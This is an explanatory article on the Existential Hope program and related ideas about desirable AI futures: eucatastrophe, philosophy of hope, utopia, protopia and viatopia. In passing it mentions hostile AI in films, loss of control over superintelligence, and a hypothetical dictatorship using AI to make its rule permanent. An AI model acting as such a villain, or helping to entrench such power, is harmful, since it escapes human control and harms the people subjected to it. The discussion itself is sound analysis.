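# Existential Hope: The Effort to Describe Desirable Futures with Advanced AI

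## What the existential hope program is and what it argues

Existential hope is an effort to describe in concrete terms good futures with advanced AI and other powerful technologies, and to get people working toward them. It is based mainly at Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that has supported work in nanotechnology, biotechnology, neurotechnology and AI since 1986. Foresight's Existential Hope program produces a podcast, a newsletter, workshops and scenarios, and supports a small group of fellows. *What if the future could actually be good?*, the program's introduction for newsletter readers, defines existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. It describes this outcome as possible but not guaranteed.

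Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit better known for campaigning on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, runs a project parallel to Foresight's called *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*. It ran a worldbuilding contest and a screenwriting competition in 2022, both for stories set in positive futures, and has organised courses and events jointly with Foresight. Philosophers and economists come to the workshops. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) lists the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the economist Robin Hanson and staff of the forecasting platform Metaculus among the speakers at a San Francisco meeting. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, was a podcast guest in June 2026, in an episode that Existential Hope released with a title attributing AI's villainous behaviour to its training. AI companies are involved mostly through individual employees.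 When Foresight Institute launched two AI scenarios in 2025, it credited people from Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind with interviews or feedback, but noted that the scenarios were nobody's official position.

Many of these people also work on existential risk, and the program developed alongside that field. Researchers there had a developed vocabulary for the worst outcomes but very little for the best ones. Rudolf and Florence, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, attribute this to a shift within the AI safety movement. Its founders talked about colonising the universe, but their successors talked about it less as powerful AI came closer. Some thought extinction so likely and near that avoiding it took all their attention. Those in policy kept quiet about science-fictional benefits to avoid looking strange, and technical researchers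 turned to concrete problems in machine learning.

The name comes from a short technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) were trying to improve the definition of existential risk when they noticed that their new definition had a positive counterpart, and they called the chance of an extremely good event an existential hope. Three years later, Allison Duettmann of Foresight borrowed the term for a website, existentialhope.com. Moore (2018) introduced the site to readers of Clearer Thinking, a reasoning-skills website, and described 24 pages of reading lists and suggested actions on subjects from life extension to AI, including a page on risks and threats. The site became a Foresight program, which Beatrice Erkers directs. The term's meaning also shifted, from a probability that one could in principle estimate to a belief that one can hold or try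 to spread.

### Basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Rudolf and Florence make this comparison because industrialisation replaced part of human manual labour with something cheaper and more powerful, and AI could do the same to mental labour. They are less sure that the change would be good, because automating mental work also means handing over decisions, and with them power.

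An existential risk is the chance of an event that destroys humanity or most of the value its future could have. The second half of that definition covers a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population stayed healthy.

The words *vision*, *forecast* and *scenario* are easy to confuse. A *vision* describes a future its author considers desirable. A *forecast* states what is likely, preferably with a date and a probability, so that later events can show it was wrong. A *scenario* is a dated account of how a possible future comes about and the conditions it depends on, and that future may be unlikely or unpleasant. For example, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. The paths they cover include one where AI capabilities level off. The scenarios are meant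 to inform policy under uncertainty, and a reader need not want any of them to come true.

Foresight's own products mix the three. Participants at the 2023 workshop wrote what the organisers called scenarios, but most are visions. One, "Flying Cows", has unlimited clean energy and electric bicycles that fly over the countryside. It mentions climate change and corporate control of AI as massive challenges that people overcame, but not how they did so. Another, "Good Singularity", does give dates, with fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress within ten years, and a peaceful and just world within fifty. It lists areas that improve, such as education and banking, but includes little about what improves them.

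The 2025 project, AI Pathways, comes much closer to real scenarios. Its two futures run to 2035 with timelines and enabling conditions. When Foresight Institute announced them, it called them starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". Foresight also commissioned Metaculus questions to collect forecasts on key milestones. Unlike a forecast, a vision is not undermined by being improbable, since the point of having one may be to make it more likely. But it is a serious objection if nobody can describe a route to it.

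### The argument in five premises

The program's case is scattered over mission statements, event pages and interviews. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Societies steer by the futures they picture.
2. The pictures of AI now in circulation are mostly bad.
3. People can produce good and credible pictures on purpose.
4. Such pictures change what people do.
5. They do so without making catastrophe more likely.

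If all five hold, paying people to write about hopeful futures is a sensible use of money and talent. Foresight Institute summarized the argument in its invitation to a February 2024 hackathon on institutions for transformative AI. It wrote that much attention goes to threats and little to what to aim for instead, "but we cannot create what we cannot imagine."

Read literally, the slogan is too strong, because people often create things they never imagined. Rudolf and Florence call the industrial revolution arguably the best thing that ever happened, but they attribute part of its success to luck, since industrial power happened to depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class. The builders of the first steam engines are unlikely to have had that society in mind. Premise 1 is easier to defend if it means that a society cannot deliberately choose a good future without first imagining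 it, though it may reach one by accident. How much societies do choose their futures this way is a historical question. In the 1950s, the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak made the best-known argument that they do.

Premise 3 is the one the program can test through its own output. Foresight Institute describes the purpose of Existential Hope as collecting positive and possible scenarios so that more people commit to building a brighter future. Showing that a scenario is possible is harder than making it pleasant, because a credible scenario needs plausible answers about who would pay for it and who would try to stop it. This is presumably why Foresight interviewed outside experts and sent its AI Pathways drafts through several rounds of feedback.

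Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1. The pictures in premise 1 are shared by a whole society and usually developed over decades without a sponsor. A society might be guided by them and still ignore the pictures in premise 4, which a nonprofit commissions and then tries to put in front of people.

The supporting examples also tend to be weaker evidence than they appear. The Future of Life Institute points to *Star Trek* and the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s as proof that stories can spark innovation. McKee, in *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, credits the Apollo Moon landings with sending record numbers of young people into science and engineering, and asks filmmakers, writers and teachers to supply visions of a solvable future today. But Apollo was a funded program that put people on the Moon, so if it inspired a generation, that is at least as much evidence for the power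 of visible achievement as for the power of imagined futures. Duettmann herself did not think imagined futures were enough. In 2018 she wanted a move from fatalism to "intelligent optimism", and said that it had to come with action items and tools.

On premise 5, Foresight's public position is balanced. Duettmann and Erkers wrote after the 2023 workshop that people need to recognise both risks and opportunities, and the hackathon invitation asked participants to map both. These are stated intentions, and they don't show what readers will do with a hopeful picture. Rudolf and Florence suggest that focusing exclusively on catastrophe may itself be dangerous. They argue that warnings draw attention to AI, which leads more people to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he became interested partly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject.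 But if warnings can lead people to build AI faster, promises of abundance surely can too. Rudolf and Florence also argue that AI models learn how to behave from text that includes people's fears about AI.

### How dark the current pictures are

Premise 2 is the easiest to check, and recent polls seem to support it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality US surveys that worded the question differently. The wording affected the results, since many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one (37% in the Pew Research Center's survey). Still, every survey found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll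 in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

Two other findings complicate this. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that large numbers of people expect AI to do a lot of good, even as worry grows. The worry also differs by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that fear for the future tends to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". So unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main cause of the fear. More basically, a poll about concern measures a mood, and someone can be worried about AI because of a layoff or an electricity bill without having any picture of 2050.

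Film fits the premise more closely, and campaigners often complain about it. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that when the group began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work featured the Terminator. The complaint is still topical. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, describes many films about technology villains, and Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, discuss how cinema's long line of killer machines now feels more real.

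Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a data newsletter's analysis, found that AI characters in films are villains about half the time. This contradicts the common view, stated in the headline of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). The newsletter's writer trained a model to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries, pick out those with an AI character and classify that character as friend or foe. The share of villains has held steady for seventy years, but films with AI in them have become more common and make up nearly 15% of mainstream releases this decade. Together the two figures imply that roughly 7% of mainstream films now have a hostile AI, and about as many have a non-hostile one.

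Endings are less bleak still. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 films by outcome and found that the machines win for good in 20 of them, while in 81 somebody stops the threat. (It is a fan's dataset, and elsewhere in the article the total is 61 films, so the proportions deserve only modest trust.)

These numbers weaken the claim that AI is nearly always the villain, but they weaken premise 2 less than they first appear to. A film can feature a friendly robot without depicting a good society. *WALL-E* has a lovable machine and a ruined Earth, and Boyd's "no doom" group includes films that are lonely or violent. Neither count shows how many films depict a world with advanced AI that a viewer would want to live in, which is the number the program needs. The most widely seen films may also be darker than the average. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in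 *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, examined nine feature films with at least 200,000 votes each on the film database IMDb and linked the live-action canon to pessimism about technology. Nine hand-picked films can illustrate that pattern but can't establish how common it is.

Mudd raises a different challenge in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, arguing that the people rushing to build AI have already imagined good futures in rich detail, including cured diseases, the end of work, uploaded minds, and cities on other planets, while catastrophe remains vague. Most people can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, but they have no image for "loss of control over superintelligence." Mudd draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that human beings had become able to produce far more than they could imagine.

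If Mudd is right, premise 2 is false as a general statement and has to be narrowed. Rudolf and Florence point toward the narrower version when they complain that the loudest technological optimists claim to take radical futures seriously but picture little beyond successful AI start-ups. On that reading, promises about AI are plentiful, but there are few detailed accounts of a good future that set out its conditions, identify who would lose out, and describe something people outside the AI industry would choose.

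## Existential hope and eucatastrophe defined

Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. It is easy to understand, and they recommend the plain phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do. But under this definition, the wrong event can count as the catastrophe. In one example, a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and everyone dies. Only the eruption meets the simple definition, but the takeover did most of the harm, because once nobody could escape the regime, something was bound to end humanity eventually.

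The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, had a wider definition that avoids this. It covers both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development, so it includes the takeover. But if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime, as in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's next example, it's no longer clear whether Bostrom's definition applies. The loss won't have been permanent if humanity later escapes, yet excluding the takeover would leave out just the kind of event people want to prevent.

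They conclude that potential is a problem because it comes in degrees, so they replace it with expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Value* here means whatever we care about and want in the world. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and existential hope is the chance of such an event.

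### A worked example

Suppose that a good future is worth 100, that extinction and every other future are worth 0, and that humanity has an even chance of the good one. The expected value of the future is then 50. If the regime takes over, people have a 10% chance of escaping it, and escape would restore their even chance of a good future, so the expected value falls to 10% of 50, or 5. The takeover destroys 90% of the expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe even if nobody has died and the regime may still fall.

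Then people escape, and expected value rises tenfold, from 5 back to 50. That makes the escape an existential eucatastrophe, although humanity is only back where it started. While the regime lasted, existential hope was the 10% chance of escape. If that chance had vanished instead, expected value would have fallen from 5 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as a second existential catastrophe.

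J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word *eucatastrophe* for the unexpected turn for the better at the end of many fairy tales. He joined the Greek prefix for "good" to *catastrophe* in its classical sense of a sudden turn. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. They add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. Inevitability matters because if life was bound to appear on the early Earth, the expected value already included it and barely changed when life arose.

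### What counts as a eucatastrophe

Surviving a danger can be a eucatastrophe, but only if survival was unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count getting past any "great filter" as one, using Robin Hanson's term for a step so improbable that it could explain why we see no other civilisations. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. If the chance of survival was 10%, surviving raises expected value from 10 to 100. If it was 95%, expected value rises only from 95 to 100, which is too small a gain to be a eucatastrophe.

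In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines how existential risk and existential hope relate in general. When success and failure are both fairly likely, success raises expected value a lot and failure lowers it a lot, so anyone who improves the odds both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The two separate when the outcome is nearly certain, because only failure would change expected value dramatically if success is almost certain, and only success would if failure is almost certain. So for someone who gives humanity roughly even odds of coming through the arrival of advanced AI, reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope may be the same work.

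Good news is harder to classify. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to make its rule permanent and tells nobody outside its inner circle. Everyone else reasonably goes on hoping for its overthrow until they find out the truth. Their estimate of the future then collapses, but the takeover had already done the damage. Likewise, if people discover that a regime was about to fall anyway, their estimate jumps even though nothing has improved.

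Greaves would prefer to count only the cause. Using a method called counterfactual imaging, she considers what would follow if an event happened, holding fixed whatever it could not influence, rather than what people should believe on learning that it had happened. By that test, neither discovery counts. She presents this only as a preference, because counting the discovery wouldn't lead anyone to spend effort badly. However, news can also be a cause. People who learn that a regime is weak may rise up when they would otherwise have stayed at home, and the news then improves their chances.

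A eucatastrophe's failure to happen is usually not a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that it would be one under Bostrom's definition, because Bostrom compares humanity with the best it could have become. They find it more natural to speak of events than of non-events. If life might have arisen on some planet and didn't, it is strange to call that a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves similarly points out that never founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet isn't an event, although founding the first one would be. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

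A numerical example shows another reason. Suppose humanity's prospects are worth 50, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough that would make them worth 500. Their expected value is then 54.5. If the breakthrough never comes, it falls to 50, a loss of about 8%. Missing an unlikely breakthrough reduces expected value only slightly, because the breakthrough's low probability meant it added little in the first place.

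### Which probabilities, and how useful the idea is

All these verdicts depend on which kind of probability is used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify only that they mean objective probabilities. Greaves rules out a person's actual confidence, because a bad day can make someone more pessimistic about humanity without any existential catastrophe having occurred. The probabilities of fundamental physics don't work either. If physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens has always had a probability of 1, and no event can change that.

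That leaves two candidates. One is the kind of chance people assign to large-scale events, as when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". This handles the secret dictatorship well, since its chance of ending is tiny whether or not anybody knows. But it requires choosing which level of description determines the chances, and biology, psychology and political science may give different answers. Greaves leans toward the other candidate, evidential probability, which is how strongly a person's evidence supports each outcome, combined with counterfactual imaging. This also has a problem, because people who have known about a takeover for thirteen years already factor it into their expectations, so they must judge it by the evidence from before it happened.

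Another difficulty remains whichever probabilities one picks. The futurist Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* that if there is no limit to how good the future could be, its expected value may be infinite or undefined. Losing most of that value then has no clear meaning. Sandberg suggests comparing ranges of outcomes instead. An event is a change for the worse if it lowers the chance of reaching some levels of value without raising the chance of reaching any other. This method can rank two futures whose averages can't be compared, but it doesn't measure how much worse one is.

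Greaves is cautious about how useful the concept of eucatastrophe will be in practice. It helps describe a lucky escape, such as a takeover that was worth almost any effort to prevent but turned out far less bad than expected. She also lists candidates that people might still bring about, such as settling space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI. But she leaves open whether working toward a eucatastrophe is justified, which depends on whether any plausible one exists and what resources it would take to make it more likely.

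Greaves also doubts one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples. They say that people who try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes are increasing existential hope. Greaves replies that if what comes is more danger, preparing for it is just an indirect way of reducing risk. Cotton-Barratt partly concedes this in a post introducing existential hope on the Effective Altruism Forum. His first example of something to aim for is government with a longer-term focus, and he says its benefit may come from lower existential risk afterwards. His other example, a society in which it is normal to care about avoiding suffering, fits the term "existential hope" better.

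### Hope without optimism

Most philosophers distinguish hope from optimism, though everyday speech often treats them as the same. On the standard account, to hope for something is to want it and to believe that it is possible but not certain. Han-Pile (2025), in *Guises of Despair*, states the belief condition as a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) analyses optimism as wanting an outcome and believing that it is more likely than not. A patient can therefore hope for a miraculous cure without being optimistic about it. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, adds that hope is compatible with pessimism and often comes with fear, since someone who fears never finding love presumably hopes to find it.

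On this account, a person can think that AI will probably kill everyone and still hope that it won't. Sandberg draws the same distinction for existential hope, writing that a hopeful person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get us through.

Most philosophers now think that the standard account leaves something out. Milona retells a case from the philosopher Adrienne Martin, in which two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, join a drug trial with less than a 1% chance of a cure. They want the cure equally and accept the same odds. Alan hopes for a cure but enrolled mainly to help future patients. Bess enrolled for the chance of a cure, which she says keeps her going. Martin argues that Bess treats the odds as good enough to justify planning and daydreaming about a cure, and treats her desire as a reason to do so.

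Another philosopher, Jack Kwong, thinks the difference is that Bess can see a way the cure might come about. Milona has a good counterexample. Someone who despairs about the melting ice caps may recover hope when a credible scientist says that a solution might exist, before hearing what it is. But Milona allows that seeing how an outcome could come about is a way to cultivate hope, even if hope doesn't require it. That gives scenario writers a reason to describe how a desirable future could come about as well as what it would be like.

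### From a probability to an attitude

The Existential Hope program has used the phrase to mean a belief almost since it began. When Moore described the website in 2018, one of its aims was already to break a cycle of pessimism and paralysis. Later, a member of the team redesigning the site joined an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope?* and said that the old site was full of people's answers to that question, including art. By then, the meaning of "hope" had clearly changed from a probability to a feeling.

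For a while, both meanings were in use. Foresight Institute's newsletter *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* contrasts acting from hope with acting from "existential angst", but it also quotes the expected-value definition of a eucatastrophe. It offers 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a better word, because most people who hear *eucatastrophe* think of a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt had run into the same problem. He told readers of his forum post that early drafts of the report used only "existential eucatastrophe", and that he and Ord chose "hope" because English has no word for the chance of a good thing. One reader objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, which is more or less what the phrase now means. The program's own page, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, describes the aim as coordination toward flourishing futures.

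Others have changed the meaning of "existential hope" further. SJ Beard, a researcher on existential risk, uses it in a talk hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge to mean the possibility that humanity can shape its own future and avoid annihilation. This definition treats avoiding the worst outcome as itself the thing to hope for.

Greaves's secret dictatorship shows most clearly what the change loses. Its subjects have plenty of hope in the new sense, but there is almost none in the original sense, because nothing they do will free them. Prospects can also improve while everyone despairs. So a survey showing that a program has made people more hopeful would not show that it had made a good future more likely. The belief that people *can* build a good future is also weak, taken literally, because it is true whether the odds are 1% or 90%. Someone deciding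 how to divide money between preventing disaster and pursuing something better needs to know those odds.

The newer sense of existential hope, as an attitude, also has advantages. A podcast can influence an attitude much more directly than it can influence the odds of a eucatastrophe, and Bess's case suggests that the attitude may lead people to attempt things that the odds alone would not. The newer sense also includes slow improvement, with no single event that multiplies expected value. And since hope doesn't require optimism, the program can in principle encourage it without playing down the danger, though whether hopeful readers become complacent is an empirical question.

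### Improving the futures in which we survive

In the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for working on good futures on the basis of expected value, without relying on anyone's attitude. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as approximately the product of two quantities. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything of value, and *flourishing* is the expected value of the future if it does. Forethought concludes that improving flourishing is of "comparable priority" to improving survival.

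The scale argument is that flourishing has more room to improve than survival does. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill uses a 20% existential risk as an illustration and puts flourishing at 10% or less. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and flourishing is at 10%, the expected value is 80% of 10, or 8. Making survival certain would raise that to 10, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80. The table gives this case and two others.

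| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Expected value | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future if we survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 72 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 80% | 90 | 72 | 18 | 8 |

In this model, the gain from flourishing is larger whenever the percentage chance of surviving is higher than the value we'd get by surviving. This is why MacAskill says the argument only needs existential risk to be below 90%. He adds that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises, as the second row shows.

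The argument also covers improvements too small to be eucatastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought article, gives an example in which governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by terrorists with bioweapons if they form a strong world government. That government would be more authoritarian and would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Always minimising existential risk would mean forming the world government, even though that is the worse choice.

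The size of the possible gain doesn't settle priorities by itself, because nobody can just set flourishing to 100. MacAskill accepts this. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Forethought's newsletter, he says that if the argument fails, it fails on tractability. He adds that AI safety and pandemic protection also looked intractable a decade ago, until people worked on them. The reader asks whether that work has made anyone safer. This is close to the question Greaves left open about eucatastrophes. It also applies to MacAskill's intermediate goal of "viatopia", a society well placed to find its way to a near-best future.

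A deeper objection is that a nearly ideal future may not be very hard to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on a restored Earth with minimal animal suffering. To most people, this would seem to achieve a good part of the value any future could have. The article expresses the same intuition, and holds that no future, however good, would justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia and accepting a 99.9% risk of extinction. If the best possible future is not much better than this utopia, many futures in which humanity survives might come close to it. Flourishing could then be 90 instead of 10, as in the table's last row, and there would again be more to gain from improving survival than from improving flourishing.

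The article rejects this as a reason to care only about survival. Different groups might divide up the future's resources and use them very differently, leaving its value somewhere in the middle, and it would be rash to rely on one contested theory of value. Common-sense utopia is also a demanding standard, and survival alone doesn't meet it. A permanent dictatorship that keeps most people miserable would fall far short of the best possible future, even if there is a low limit on how good the future can be. But the objection does undermine any confident estimate for flourishing. MacAskill's 10% rests on a view about how much better than common-sense utopia a future could be, and no observation can check that view.

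## Utopia, protopia and other kinds of desirable future

MacAskill's comparison needs only a number for the best future humanity could reach, but anyone describing a good future has to decide what kind of future to describe. The traditional answer is a finished society that has solved its main problems. In 1516, Thomas More invented the word *utopia*, from the Greek for "no place", for an imaginary island with such a society. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, prefers to picture steady improvement that never ends. MacAskill wants people to aim for a society that hasn't settled on a destination but is well equipped to find one.

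### Utopia, and Popper's case against blueprints

A complete picture of a desirable future is useful because people can compare the present with it and see what to change. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), the hero falls asleep in Boston and wakes in the year 2000 to find that America has peacefully become egalitarian. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter*, the book led to Bellamy Societies around the country that pressed for reforms, and a wave of utopian books by other writers followed.

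The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was a dangerous way to use an ideal. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he attacked what he called utopian engineering, in which reformers decide what the ideal society is, then draw up a blueprint and judge every measure by whether it brings the blueprint closer. Rebuilding a whole society takes a strong central authority and disrupts many people's lives for a long time. The authority has to ignore most of their complaints to finish the work. But some complaints are reasonable, and by ignoring those too, even a well-meaning ruler can't find out whether the plan is working. Because everything changes at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result. The work also outlasts the planners, and if their successors want a different ideal, people's sacrifices were for nothing.

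Popper added in a later lecture, "Utopia and Violence", that no scientific method can settle a disagreement about ultimate ends. If two groups each insist on their entire blueprint, they can't settle the dispute by argument and will probably settle it by force.

He recommended piecemeal engineering instead, in which reformers fight the worst and most urgent evils, one institution at a time. His examples included unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and changes to schooling. If one of these fails, it does limited damage and people can adjust it. It's also easier to agree that mass unemployment is bad than to agree on the ideal life.

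Popper accepted that reformers could have an ideal society in mind, but objected to treating it as a plan. This objection is weak against most of the existential hope program's work, because a nonprofit that publishes a scenario can't impose it on anyone. It applies much more strongly to a government or company that has transformative AI and a preferred future.

Stephen Cave, who directs research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wants to keep utopian thinking while learning from the turmoil of the twentieth century. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse isn't enough. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He calls his proposal a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", and asks how AGI could help to establish the conditions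 for human flourishing. Establishing these conditions is a more modest goal than building a finished society, and people could share them while living in very different ways.

Religious thinkers arrived at a similar combination long ago. *Limiting the dangers of utopian hope* describes Jewish and Christian interpretations of apocalyptic belief in which only God knows what the ideal society looks like and when it will come. Believers could therefore keep hoping for it while regarding any attempt to force it into existence as foolish and dangerous. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, finds a secular version, "hope without guarantees", in the best utopian writers. Popper would not have thought a visionary's humility was enough, though. In his account, the size of the job makes rulers lose touch with the public however modest they are, so he would have asked which institutions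 let people stop the project.

Cave's essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for writing about AGI that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists the institute's directors as Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the lab's founders, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view. Cave works for a university, but the institute belongs to a company that is trying to build AGI.

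### Kelly's protopia

Kelly coined *protopia* in 2011 in The Technium post *Protopia*, which defined it as a state that is slightly better today than it was yesterday. In a later essay, he suggests an improvement of 1% or 2% a year. Compounded, 1% a year makes things twice as good in about 70 years, and 2% in about 35. He thinks we already live in a protopia, since roads, libraries, laws and literacy all accumulated this way. In his view, the world can be 49% terrible at any moment, and people notice the small surplus of good mainly in retrospect.

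He considers utopia impossible because every solution creates new problems, as when ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity. He also considers it undesirable, because people keep changing their minds about what matters and "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". In a protopia, the range of choices grows. Three hundred years ago most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith or baker, and each round of problems and solutions since then has added a few more ways to live.

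It isn't clear what 1% better means, because there is no common unit for weighing harms such as shipwrecks against benefits such as literacy. Very powerful AI poses a more serious difficulty. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats protopia and Popper's piecemeal engineering as the same approach, and objects that solving urgent problems one by one won't work when many huge ones arrive together. Society might speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for security and better judgement. Either would be an improvement in some respect, but a rule of fixing the most urgent problem might favour quick gains at the expense of the long term.

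Kelly partly concedes the point, saying that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding, and that a nuclear war or an asteroid could set civilisation back by ages. He also expects AI to cause the greatest problems people have ever had. If problems grow with the power of the invention, one may eventually be too large for the next invention to fix. Kelly answers that dystopian visions help by prompting people to build protections such as asteroid tracking, so his approach relies on others to prevent catastrophe.

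Protopias are also hard to picture. Kelly says this is because they contain as many new problems as new benefits, and the mixture is difficult to predict. In the original post, he challenged readers to name one science fiction future that was both plausible and desirable. The Protopian Prize, a competition for hopeful science fiction, has since adopted his term.

### Viatopia

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Viatopia is his way of planning without that knowledge. He defines it as an intermediate stage where society is "on track" for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, lost hikers who don't know where they should end up can still climb to higher ground and look around.

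He avoids utopias because, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have described perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers, and he sees no reason to think that our own attempts would fare better. He and Toby Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity would debate what a good life is before committing to an answer. He now regards this as one possible form of viatopia.

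To make the idea more specific, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used *primary goods* to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalents for a whole society include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures open, give people the ability and motivation to reflect on their values, arrange debates so that better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. An earlier definition of his, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, also required that many different moral views be able to flourish. He calls the current list provisional.

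The weak point in the idea of viatopia is the phrase "on track". *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, from the same body of work, describes several ways in which a society might reach a near-best future. The range of near-best futures may be so wide that many societies would reach one without trying. If the range is narrow, people might still converge on the correct moral view and act on it, or a few people might hold that view and reach a good enough compromise with everyone else. A society hardly needs the special conditions of viatopia if the range is wide. If it's narrow, success depends on reflection and compromise leading to a near-best future, which those conditions can encourage but not guarantee.

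MacAskill's criticism of protopia also applies to his own list. The list includes both technological capability and safety, but new capability can raise the risk of catastrophe, at least for a while. Unless he ranks the items, the list doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

### How different the best futures might be

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do all day if they no longer had to work. index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly* summarises its premise as a world that is "already solved", in which AI has brought enormous prosperity and made work unnecessary. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, since people could still study, exercise and bring up children. Under deep redundancy, those activities lose their practical point too. A drug could keep someone as fit as running does, and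 a machine might be a better teacher than any parent.

Much of present life consists of dealing with problems, so "present life without its problems" may not describe anything. Kelly rejects utopia for this reason and thinks it would soon be boring, while Bostrom treats the difficulty as a question to work on. One of his suggestions, discussed in an interview with Clearer Thinking, concerns "quiet" values, which are too faint for us to notice while we attend to more urgent needs.

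Bostrom has also argued that we might be wrong about both the details and the scale of a good future. He imagines great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing a large supply of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes' list leaves out music, friendship by letter and nearly everything else that people live for. If we picture a good future as our own lives with more money and less illness, we could likewise be leaving out most of what would make it good.

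There is a reasonable argument that he is right. Small differences in brain chemistry already separate the best moments of a life from the ordinary ones, and human brains are nowhere near the physical limits on what a mind could be. Minds closer to those limits might have experiences far better than any person has had. The uncertain step is whether people would value such experiences, since they may not care about a life so unlike their own, or even recognise it as good. If they would, common-sense utopia falls well short of the best possible future and MacAskill's 10% looks less strange, although the comparison with apes can't establish that figure.

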